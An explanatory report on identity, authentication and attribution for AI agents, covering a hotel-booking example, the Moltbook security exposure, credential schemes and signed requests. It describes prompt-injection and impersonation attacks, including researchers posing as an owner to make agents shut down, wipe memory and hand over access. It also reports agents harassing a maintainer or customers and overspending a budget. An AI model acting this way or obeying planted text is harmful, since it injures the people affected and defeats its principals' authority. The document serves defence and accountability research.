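# Authentication, isolation and monitoring for AI agents on shared platforms, and how agent behaviour is attributed

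## The parties behind an agent's action, and what attribution means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. On each pass through the loop, the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools and observes the result (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). Ordinary software around the model turns its text into web requests, payments or messages, and feeds the results back as text. Agents now post on forums, buy things, submit code and call other companies' services, often through accounts that prove little about who or what is acting. Attribution means tracing an action to the model that generated it, the running copy of the agent, the party that deployed the agent, the instruction that triggered the action and the authority the action carried.

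### The parties to a hotel booking

Suppose a traveller asks an online assistant, which is an AI agent, to book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon for no more than $900. A small travel company is the agent's operator: it deploys the agent, writes its standing instructions and chooses its tools. The traveller is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Often one person is both operator and principal, such as a programmer who runs a coding agent on her own projects. The language model runs on the servers of an AI company, the vendor, which logs every model call under the travel company's account.

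The agent handles the flight itself and starts a sub-agent to deal with the hotel. The sub-agent goes to a booking marketplace, where agents working for hotels, agencies and other travellers also hold accounts and interact. This kind of service is called a platform. An hour later, the traveller has a non-refundable booking for a $1,400 suite. The traveller is the affected party here, but if the sub-agent had flooded a hotel with fake reservations, the affected party would be the hotel.

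The chain can involve more companies than this. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Any of the three agents may be at fault. Without records that link the steps, the user cannot work out which company owes the refund.

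How much anyone can do about this depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation controls every agent, environments that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet, which no central authority governs. On a shared platform, nearly every agent is external to nearly everyone else, but the US standards agency NIST has begun with the easiest case, agents inside enterprises. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on these agents and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

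### Five questions in one

Asking who booked the suite means asking five things at once, and an answer to one of them settles surprisingly little about the rest.

| Question | An answer in the booking case | What that answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The vendor's model, in a particular version | Which of the many agents that run on the same model |
| Which instance? | The sub-agent that started at 14:02 for this traveller | Who runs it, and what set it off |
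| Which operator? | The travel company | Whether the company, the traveller or a stranger prompted the purchase |
| Whose instruction prompted the act? | Perhaps a sentence in the hotel's own listing | Whether the author of that sentence had any right to direct the agent |
| Under whose authority? | The traveller's, up to $900 | Why the agent went past the limit |

The model's name narrows the search least. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, note that two deployments of the same weights (the numbers a model learned in training) share one identity at the level of the model, however differently they behave. The agent that acted on the marketplace was an instance, or one running copy, of the model. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, tie an instance to a particular user, with its own interaction history, tools and memory. They compare it to a process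 on a computer, since several processes may run the same program. Identity systems have often failed to make this distinction. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that IETF working groups recently discussed the problem in OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software access to accounts, whose client identifiers have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it.

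*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent attribution" more narrowly, to mean finding the operator responsible for deploying the agent. An affected party will usually want to find the operator first, because the operator can switch the agent off. But the operator's account may carry only a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues therefore treat linking to a legal identity as a separate step, which they call identity binding and compare to licence plates and vehicle registries. The link need not be public. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar standard for acts with legal consequences, such as fraud. It calls for a reliable path from the action to a definite legal principal, with due process controlling who may follow it.

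Knowing the operator is not enough to establish whose instruction prompted the purchase. The main agent may have dropped the budget when it handed over the task, or the hotel's listing may have contained a sentence telling any visiting agent to choose the suite. The second case would be prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does. Ordinary logs are poor at distinguishing these two cases. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which then calls an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would require every log entry to name the agent that planned the action separately from the agent that executed it. Each entry would also record the tool, the chain back to the original principal, the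 authority in force and the rules that the system checked.

Authority is a separate matter. The traveller authorised $900 of spending, and nothing in a hotel's listing can raise that limit, though it may well get the sub-agent to exceed it. Otsuka and colleagues state that each handover of authority must narrow the set of permitted actions. As Flanagan notes, establishing that an agent has authority for an action does not necessarily require knowing who conferred it. For example, a marketplace that could check the $900 limit could refuse any sale above it without learning the traveller's name.

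Even all five answers do not settle who is to blame. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, review scholarship that divides accountability into three phases. A party gives an account of its conduct, others question it, and they then reach a judgement and perhaps impose a sanction. Attribution identifies whom to call to account, which may be several parties. Chan and colleagues mention the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the corporation that employs them.

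### Organic, manipulated and adversarial behaviour

Suppose the hotel refuses a refund, and the sub-agent's account publicly replies that the manager is a thief who deserves to lose the business. At least three sequences of events could have produced that message.

The behaviour is organic if it came from the agent's standing instructions, with nobody steering the particular act. For example, the travel company might have told its agents never to accept a first refusal, and the model's output escalated from there. The behaviour is manipulated if an unseen party steered the act through covert prompting, a stolen account or prompt injection. A rival hotel might have planted a prompt injection in a review that the agent read. The behaviour is adversarial if the operator deployed the agent to commit such acts in order to harm or deceive others. The travel company might be a front that extracts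 refunds by intimidation.

The manager sees the same words from the same account each time. The three histories differ in whether the push towards abuse came from no one in particular, from an outsider, or from an operator who wanted it. An investigator who had the complete text the instance received before it wrote the message, and who knew who had supplied each part, could usually tell which. Some cases are still hard to classify. If an operator privately dictates one post to a supposedly autonomous agent, the operator is also an unseen party, and whether to call the act manipulated or adversarial depends on why the operator deployed the agent.

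Chocron and colleagues sort harm only by the operator's intent, so they class harm from both a badly configured agent and a hijacked one as unintentional. That suits their purpose, because the operator is not trying to evade a trace in either case. Someone who has to stop the messages needs to distinguish the two, because rewriting the agent's instructions will not keep out a thief who has the account's password.

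In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun. An 1,100-word attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity on the code-sharing platform GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This pattern, visible from outside, is good evidence that software was doing the posting, but it doesn't show whether a person had told the software what to post.

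The operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement published by The Shamblog, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and reported sending the agent little more than replies of five to ten words. The standing instructions the operator shared included "Don't stand down" but nothing that called for malice. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted alone, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the post, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an AI (a possibility that also applies to posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents). His estimates are careful, but he was the target of the attack and relied partly on a statement he could not verify. He acknowledges that the operator may have invented the whole document. The messages between operator and agent during those 59 hours would settle much of the question, but Shambaugh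 had logs only of the agent's actions on GitHub. The operator had also switched between models from several vendors, so no single vendor had a complete record either.

### Authentication, authorisation and isolation

Platforms have older controls that bear on these questions. Authentication checks that a request comes from the holder of a given identity, such as the sub-agent's account on the marketplace. Authorisation determines what that party may do, such as book a hotel for up to $900. Isolation limits what an agent can reach, so the sub-agent cannot open the traveller's mailbox or read the passwords of the travel company's other agents. Authentication and authorisation are easy to confuse, but Flanagan warns that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether a service should allow it.

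Much authentication on the web uses bearer tokens, such as API keys, the secret strings that programs send with their requests to a service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use, without showing possession of a cryptographic key. A token in a log entry therefore shows only that someone had it, which could be the sub-agent, another of the company's agents or a thief. If ten agents share one key, a platform cannot tell from the key which of them made a given request. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

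A public-key signature gives stronger proof. The agent's software holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. From the private key and the exact text of a request, the software computes a signature. Anyone can check it against the public key, and the check fails if a single character of the request has changed. The private key never travels, so a thief who intercepts one signed request cannot sign a different one. (The thief might still send the same request twice, unless it carries a timestamp or a number that the platform accepts only once.)

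A valid signature still shows only that something with access to the key signed the request. If injected text has turned the sub-agent abusive, its software will sign the abusive message with the correct key, and authentication will succeed. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about credentials for a running process, which prove that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection but guarantee nothing about what it will do next. Of the five questions, good authentication can answer the one about the instance and help with the one about the operator, but it can't show whose instruction prompted the act.

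### Evidence in separate hands

Chocron and colleagues observe that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. Agents leave accounts, network traffic and timestamps behind, but different parties hold these records. In the case of the abusive message, the hotel manager has the text, the account name and the time, and the marketplace can add the token and a network address. None of this identifies the vendor, let alone the session in which the model wrote the message.

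The vendor has that session's input and output text, time and account. But it sees only what crosses its own interface, so it did not see the message reach the hotel. A complaint from the hotel manager gives it no efficient way to find that session among the great many running at the time. The travel company has the standing instructions and the agent's software, and may have good reason to keep quiet about both. If the operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, there is no vendor's log to search. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, was attributed only when the victim's investigation and OpenAI's were connected.

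Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part under a shared identifier, so that an auditor can later link the records. They add that an agent's records of itself, however useful, are not enough on their own to give a third party proof that the operator cannot disown. There is also a case for keeping some records separate. Flanagan imagines a person who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a price and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. No party to the booking needs all of these details, and an identifier that linked everything her agents did could expose them.

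Human attackers pose the same difficulty, but investigators do solve such cases by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal process. Chocron and colleagues accept that these methods suffice for individual incidents but worry about the volume of cases. Each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, with separate permissions and delays, while an agent acts at machine speed on many services. One operator can run many agents at once, and a single task may start several agents and sessions.

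Agents also cause harm that no operator intended. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent instructed to reduce cancellations. Guilt-laden messages turn out to work, and the agent escalates them into harassment. Unlike a person who harasses customers, the company running the agent may not know about the harassment until someone complains, and the recipients may not be able to work out where to send a complaint.

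## Why weak accounts left Moltbook's posts unattributable

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. Within days, screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete had spread worldwide, and people were arguing about whether any agent had done this unprompted. They could not settle the question from Moltbook's accounts, because an account proved very little about who or what was posting.

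### What an account proved

Registering an agent took one web request. The owner told the agent to read a page of instructions on the site, and the agent sent Moltbook its name and a description. Playbooks, a directory of add-ons for agents, hosts an early copy of those instructions. The registration request in that copy contains no password or other proof of identity. Moltbook's server sent back an API key, a verification code and a link for claiming the agent. The agent passed the link to its owner, who posted a message on X to confirm ownership.

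The only link between an agent and a human was a message showing that someone in control of a particular X account was willing to claim the agent, and an X account need not carry a real name. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) counted 18,651 X accounts listed as owners and labels the 30.9% with no followers "burner" accounts. Some of these may belong to people who only read X, but even then, an account with no followers gives an investigator little help in identifying its owner.

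Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) limited each X account to one agent. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*, researchers at the security company Zenity Labs easily got round this rule by opening several accounts, and they used coordinated upvotes to get their posts noticed.

After registering, an agent sent its API key with every request. A later version of the joining instructions, hosted on the add-on site ClawHub, includes the line "Your API key is your identity". The key was a bearer token that wasn't tied to a particular model, machine or running copy of the agent, so an owner could paste it into a short script and post by hand.

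In *Hacking Moltbook*, Gal Nagli of the cloud security company Wiz reports that Moltbook had no way to verify that a poster was an AI and no limit on how fast one party could register accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Nagli had his own agent register a million accounts, though Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* puts the number at just over 400,000. In *Undercover on Moltbook* (2026), a researcher at the security company Tenable describes building a command-line tool that could post, comment, follow and upvote, registering a few accounts with it and posing as a bot, apparently without anyone noticing.

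### The open database

All this would have limited attribution even if Moltbook had kept its data secure, and it had not. The site ran on Supabase, a service that provides ready-made databases for web applications. Supabase lets developers publish one of their keys in a site's code, and the key is harmless as long as the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked those rules. Nagli found the key in code that every visitor's browser downloads, used it to query the table of agents, and got back the API keys of the site's most popular accounts. (Schlicht had announced on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for Moltbook and had left that to AI.)

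The table held about 1.5 million API keys, one for every registered agent, and the tokens and codes for claiming those agents. Other tables held 4,060 private conversations between agents and personal details of about 17,000 owners. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same flaw, and 404 Media reported on 31 January that anyone could take control of any agent on the site. Its journalists confirmed this by changing O'Reilly's Moltbook account with his permission, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*.

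Reports disagree about how many email addresses were exposed, mainly because the addresses were in two tables. One listed the owners, and the other held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for early access to a planned developer product. Wiz gives a headline figure of 35,000 without breaking it down. Neowin gives 20,000 in its headline, but 35,000 plus a further 29,631 in its text. If Wiz's 35,000 covers both tables, only about 5,400 of the owners had an address on file. That is plausible, since X did not always pass on an owner's email and Nagli's query to the owners' table skipped blank entries.

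Wiz's ownership figures show that the number of accounts on Moltbook was no guide to the number of parties behind them, but they don't show how many agents a typical owner ran. Wiz divides 1.5 million agents by 17,000 owners to get about 88 agents per person, and concludes that the site was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". But an agent could register without anyone claiming it, and many of the registrations may have been Nagli's own. If the total included all of his million accounts, the average for everyone else falls to about 29. The agents may also have been spread unevenly, with most owners having one and a few having thousands.

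### What became of authorship

The write access did the most damage. Without logging in, Nagli replaced the title and text of an existing post with a short test message. His request changed nothing else, so the original author's name would have stayed on the post. Moltbook's first repair, at 23:29 UTC on 31 January, stopped outsiders from reading the table of keys, but they could still edit posts until 00:44 the next morning. Wiz reports no malicious edits, but at least two researchers had found the way in within four days of the launch, and readers can't tell from a post of that period alone whether the named account wrote it.

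An edit could also have manipulated agents whose own accounts were untouched. Thousands of agents read the popular posts, so a stranger could have added a prompt injection to one of those posts, and agents that followed it would have responded under their own names, with their own valid keys. If someone later restored the original text, the page might show no sign of the manipulation.

Loose ownership also meant that one person could be behind many agents. If forty agents agreed under a post that agents need a private language, they might have forty owners, or one owner with forty X accounts. Li found 1,448 groups of three or more agents whose names differed only by a number or a common suffix, and these groups made up 31% of the agents in the early data. The largest had 167 members, all named after "coalition_node". Shared names suggest a common owner but don't prove one, since another large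 group was called "Gpt", a name many unconnected people might choose. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in that period, with timing that suggested a common script.

The keys were bearer tokens, so a post made with a stolen key looked exactly like one made by the owner. The site may have had some further evidence. Moltbook's *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists IP addresses and timestamps among the data it collected, and sudden use of a key from a new address would have been a warning sign. However, the policy lists these next to browser types and pages visited, so it may describe people browsing the site rather than agents posting to it. Readers had no access to such data either way.

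Some of the private messages on Moltbook contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. Anyone who copied a key could have run a model on the victim's account, and OpenAI would have logged that use as the victim's. An investigator who found Moltbook's records unreliable could therefore have been misled by OpenAI's too.

### Which questions still had answers

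Some posts from the first weekend have an agent announcing that it is conscious. One of the five attribution questions is which model produced such a post, and the account did not record this because it held only the name and description sent with the registration request. Another is which instance posted it, and the account did not show this either, because every copy of the agent, and every person with the key, would have posted in the same way.

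Moltbook did not record what an agent had read or what its owner had typed, so its records could not show whose instruction prompted a post. The instruction could also have come from Moltbook itself, a source few readers of the screenshots would have considered. The programmer Simon Willison noted that agents on the site fetched its instructions every four hours and followed them. Li reports that those instructions suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". An agent musing about its own existence may just have been following that suggestion. Whoever controlled the instructions could have steered a large share of the agents at once.

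There is also no way to tell whether an owner had authorised what their agent posted. By claiming an agent, an owner accepted it as theirs, but Moltbook kept no record of what the owner had allowed it to do.

Only the question of who operated an agent has even a partial answer. A claimed agent was linked to an X handle, and Moltbook might have been able to add an email or IP address. For a post made while the database was open, even the handle is only a lead, because anyone might have written the post.

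The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation online, reached a similar view at the time after examining about 47,000 posts from the first three days. Its *Flash Brief: Emergent Adversarial and Coordinated Behavior on MOLTBOOK*, as quoted by Li, called the attribution of content to humans or AI "fundamentally ambiguous". The institute also concluded that people could influence what agents posted through several channels that the site's design could not block. Li objects that the institute treated a difficulty as a conclusion, and tries to separate autonomous from human-prompted agents by how regularly they posted. But this method sorts accounts by their habits and cannot identify the author of a given post, and Li had no posts of known origin to test it on. The institute's judgement is still correct about what could be proved from Moltbook's own accounts.

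People who made progress in attributing posts relied on evidence from outside Moltbook. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Even the second finding is less certain than it would be on a secure site, because someone could have deleted or altered a post while the database was open.

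### What changed afterwards

Wiz and Moltbook closed the last of the known security holes at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after Nagli first made contact. Li reports that when the site reopened on 3 February after an outage, it had reset every agent's token, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The reset made stolen keys useless from then on, but it could not establish who had written the posts already on the site.

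Moltbook then added checks on both owners and agents. A later copy of the joining instructions, skills.cat's *moltbook bot*, requires owners to verify an email address before they post the message on X. This lets them log in and manage the account, which is useful after a theft, but a new email address is as easy to get as a new X account.

The check on agents, introduced in February, is a reverse CAPTCHA, easy for language models but slow for people. To post, an agent has to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem, written in deliberately garbled text, within a short time. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person can still solve it by hand or pass it to a language model, then post whatever they like through a script. A correct answer therefore shows at most that the poster had access to a language model, as almost anyone with an internet connection now does. It does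 not show that a model wrote the post, let alone that it did so unprompted.

The check can also reject genuine agents. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of culture among Moltbook's agents, judges the prolific account eudaemon_0 very likely to be automated. Moltbook suspended the account for failing a verification challenge, then reinstated it as verified. The study also notes that the check can conflict with good security practice, because an agent configured to ignore instructions in other people's posts, as a defence against prompt injection, might be unable to answer a challenge that arrives in the same way.

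On 10 March 2026, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. Meta did not disclose the price. It hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr, and in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026), it praised their "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". By June the site listed 2.9 million registered agents, but humans had verified only about 207,000 of them, or 7%.

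Within days of the purchase, Moltbook rewrote its terms. The January version made agents responsible for what they posted and left owners to monitor them. The new version makes users fully responsible for their agents' actions, according to Digital Today. This is more sensible, since nobody can sue or fine an agent, but it does little for an injured party who cannot find the user.

Moltbook was still running in late 2026. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. A September study, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), gives the best indication of how well an outsider can trace a Moltbook account to its owner. Of the 181,946 agents in its data, 97% displayed an owner's X handle, which was still the only public link from an agent to a person. The researchers wanted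 to survey owners, so they looked for ways to contact the people behind 1,494 agents. They found a usable email address for 58, could reach another 1,180 only by direct message on X, and had no way to contact the remaining 256.

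## Giving each agent an identity and authenticating its requests

On Moltbook, a valid API key showed only that the sender had the key. A platform that wants better evidence has to decide what an agent's identity refers to and how the agent proves it with each request.

### What the identity refers to

The booking marketplace could register the software, the running instance, the travel company that operates it, or the traveller it works for.

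Identifying an agent by its software, as in "hotel agent, version 3.2", lets the marketplace block a release with a known fault. The name is weak evidence of anything else, because many operators may run the same release and a program can easily send a false name. Web browsers, for example, have long identified themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text that any other program can copy.

If each instance has its own name, the marketplace can stop the sub-agent that started at 14:02 and leave the company's other agents running. But a sub-agent may exist for only two minutes, so the marketplace would keep encountering new names with no history to judge them by. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public whether the details in an agent's identity should be fixed or should last only as long as a task.

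Naming the operator gives the marketplace someone to contact and a record of past conduct, but it does not tell the operator's agents apart. Naming the traveller shows whose money is at stake but not whether a person or a program placed the order, and it reveals more about the traveller's private life than the other three options.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. This would probably suit a shared platform too, with each instance's name listed under its operator's. The platform can check the operator's name itself, but it usually has to rely on the operator to identify each instance, so a dishonest operator can give one agent many names or have many agents share one.

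### Credentials, from API keys to hardware attestation

A credential is whatever the agent presents to prove its identity. The table runs from the weakest common kind to the strongest.

| Credential | How the agent gets it | How to revoke it | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The platform generates it once, and the operator copies it into the agent's settings | The platform deletes it, which cuts off every agent that shares it | Full use from any machine until someone notices |
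| Short-lived token | An authorisation server issues it for a few minutes or an hour | Usually by waiting for it to expire | Use from any machine until it expires, often at one service only |
| Token bound to a key | As above, but the server adds a fingerprint of the agent's public key | By waiting, or by blocking the key | Almost nothing without the private key |
| Workload identity | A helper program on the machine recognises the process and gives it a certificate | The operator removes the process from a register, and the certificate soon expires | Use of a copied private key until the certificate expires |
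| Hardware attestation | A chip signs a fingerprint of the running software, and a verifier approves it | The verifier removes the software or the chip from its approved list | Little from copied files, since the key stays in the hardware |

An API key is the simplest credential to check, because the platform looks it up in a list. NIST points out that static keys usually give broad access and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

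A short-lived token limits the damage if it is stolen. The authorisation server issues the token as a small signed record containing the agent's name, the service that may accept it, the permitted actions and the expiry time. The service checks the signature and the time without contacting the server. This makes checking fast, but a revoked token keeps working until it expires. The service can avoid this by checking every token with the server, which adds a request each time. The agent also needs a way to obtain new tokens. If it uses a permanent password stored in the same folder as the token, a thief will take the password too.

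Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, makes a stolen token nearly useless without the agent's private key. The agent's software creates a key pair, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the software sends the token and a newly signed proof, which contains the public key, the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the method and address match the request and that the proof is recent. If the service records the unique numbers, it can also reject a proof that has already been used. The proof does not cover the body of the request, so DPoP does not protect the message's content.

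Mutual TLS does much the same at the level of the connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the website presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the agent also presents one and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key. The service then compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the token. The main difficulty in practice is that many sites decrypt traffic on a separate server in front of the application, and this server has to reliably pass on which certificate it received.

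With either method, someone still has to get a first secret onto the machine, a step that workload identity is meant to remove. Booth and colleagues list one such system, SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), among the standards NIST may use. When a process asks for an identity, a helper program on the same machine checks facts the operating system reports, such as the process's user account or the software package it came from. If these match an entry the operator has registered, the helper gives the process a certificate, which often lasts an hour, and renews it automatically. The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is extending the idea to programs that call one another across systems.

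Workload identity was designed for ordinary server programs and fits agents imperfectly. Identical copies of a program normally match the same entry and receive the same name, so an operator who wants to tell them apart has to arrange that separately. Workload identity also depends on whoever issues the certificates. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that a compromised certificate authority can let attackers pose as trusted agents.

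Hardware attestation gives an outsider evidence of what software is running without relying on the operator's word. A security chip, or the processor itself, computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. It signs the fingerprint together with a random number the verifier has just sent, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with those of approved releases. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old signed fingerprint.

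Software only partly determines an agent's behaviour, though. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the fingerprint covers only the operator's own program. It also can't usefully cover files that keep changing. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents that gives the model files of instructions and background on every turn. The agent can edit these files. A fingerprint that included them might be out of date within hours, while one that left them out would be the same for a courteous agent and an abusive one.

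### One signed request

Most of these credentials establish who is connecting. A signature on the request can also prove to other people later what the agent asked for.

Suppose the sub-agent orders a standard room for $310. Its software prepares a web request with a method (POST, used to submit something), an address, headers and a body that contains the hotel, room and price. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published in 2024 as RFC 9421, lets the software choose which parts to sign. The software copies those parts into a block of text in a fixed order and signs the block with its private key. It adds two headers, one listing the signed parts and the other containing the signature. The marketplace rebuilds the same block from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

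For a purchase, a sensible signature would cover the following:

| Signed part | Value in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method and path | POST, to the bookings page | Someone reusing the signature for a different operation |
| Site | The marketplace's domain name | Someone presenting the request to another site |
| Content-Digest header | A fingerprint of the body | Someone changing the room or the price |
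| Signature-Agent header | The travel company's domain name | Someone relabelling the request as another operator's |
| Creation and expiry times | 14:02:00 and 14:03:00 | Someone sending a captured request the next day |
| Nonce | A random number for this request only | Someone sending the request twice within the minute |
| Key identifier | A fingerprint of the public key | Confusion between the company's old and new keys |

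RFC 9421 doesn't specify how the marketplace finds the right public key. Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group on automated web traffic, is developing a protocol for this. In the version the IETF posted in August 2026, the Signature-Agent header points to a list of the operator's public keys, in a standard format at a standard address. The marketplace fetches the travel company's list, finds the key with the matching identifier and verifies the signature. Platforms will usually save a copy of the list to avoid fetching it for every request. If someone steals the private key, the company can remove the matching public key from its list, but a platform with a saved copy may accept signatures made with the stolen key until it next updates that copy.

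The marketplace then checks the time and the nonce. It rejects the request if it arrives after 14:03, and it stores the nonce until then so that it can reject a second copy. Without the stored nonce, anyone who captured the request could send it again within the minute, and the traveller might pay for two rooms.

A signature under RFC 9421 does not cover the body of a request directly. The sender must put a hash of the body in the Content-Digest header and sign that header, and the marketplace must recompute the hash from the body it received. If either side skips its step, an order can change from "standard room, $310" to "suite, $1,400" without invalidating the signature. Encryption does not prevent this, because requests often pass through security filters or delivery networks that decrypt them and send them on. An intruder or a faulty program at any of these points could change the order.

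Leaving the body out of the signature also weakens later evidence of what was ordered. If the signature covers the body, the marketplace can show that the travel company's key signed an order for a suite. Otherwise, the company can truthfully say that it signed a request to the bookings page and that nothing ties its key to the choice of room.

The early Web Bot Auth drafts, from 2025, required the signature to cover the site's domain or the full address, the timestamps and the key identifier, but not the request's method or body. That minimum is reasonable for a crawler that only reads public pages, but a platform where agents spend money or publish under their own names should require more.

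The rules may still change, because the working group adopted its main draft, Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), only on 1 September 2026, and the draft is not yet a standard. An undated guide on a personal blog, *web-bot-auth*, gives 30 April 2026 as the group's deadline for submitting its specifications for approval, so the work appears to be late. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish each agent's purpose and expected rate of requests alongside its keys. Operators write these cards themselves, so the stated purpose is unverified, but a platform could compare the expected rate with the actual one.

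Adoption is also uneven. According to the blog guide, OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, Google has been experimenting with signatures for its Google-Agent, and Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Vercel can verify them for the sites they serve. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, reported in August that some cloud-based agents sign their traffic, while other agents act through a person's own browser or phone and may be impossible to distinguish from that person.

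### Checking who is instructing the agent

An agent also has to identify who sent each message, because it may receive messages from its owner, customers, strangers and other agents, often through the same chat channel or inbox.

Shapira and colleagues tested what happens when people exploit this. They ran six OpenClaw agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, on isolated virtual machines. The agents had persistent memory, email, command-line access and accounts on private Discord chat servers. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents through impersonation, social pressure and other means. Shapira and colleagues documented eleven cases in which something went wrong, along with several failed attempts. They set out to find what could happen and did not estimate how often such attacks succeed.

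In the impersonation test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. This failed at first, in a channel where the agent had already refused the researcher's requests for sensitive information, because the agent checked the permanent ID that Discord gives every account. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record there of the earlier exchange, and it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages. It then followed instructions to shut down, delete its memory and configuration files, and reassign administrative access.

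Discord's permanent IDs were the same in both attempts, but the agent did not use them in the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, though they note that this would help only on Discord and that other services may have no equivalent. The model would also still have to compare the IDs itself. A safer design has ordinary software check the sender's ID before the message reaches the model, and refuse a command such as a shutdown from any account but the owner's, whatever the model outputs.

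The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful, so the researchers often did not need to impersonate anyone. One researcher told an agent that time was running out and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the contents of nine. Better authentication would not have prevented this, because the agent did not restrict the request to its owner.

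Impersonation can also happen within the text that reaches the model. A model receives its user's messages, web pages and tool results as one long sequence, with markers to separate them. Someone who controls a web page can write a passage that looks like a new message from the user. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models treat these fakes as real. In one test, the attacker's tasks and the user's tasks come from the same pool, so the attacker asks only for things a real user might ask for. This separates the problem of a model mistaking who sent a request from that of getting it to do something harmful. Without an attack, every model made the correct tool call more than 95% of the time, so the difficulty of the tasks could explain few of the failures under attack.

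Signatures offer limited protection against this kind of spoofing. The agent's software can verify that a message came from the owner, but it then passes the message to the model as text, alongside whatever the web page contained.

### Shared keys, multiple identities and borrowed sessions

Some failures remain even when every signature is valid and no key has been stolen. The most common occurs when people lend agents their personal or workplace credentials, a practice NIST reports is now common. Running an agent on an employee's laptop under the employee's account has the same effect, because the records attribute the agent's commands to the employee. Either way, the employer can no longer be sure whether the employee or the agent acted, and the employee can plausibly blame the agent for anything that went wrong.

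Agents may ask users for their credentials. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools, has a feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to obtain a password and then act as the user, and notes that the protocol includes a caution against requesting sensitive information this way.

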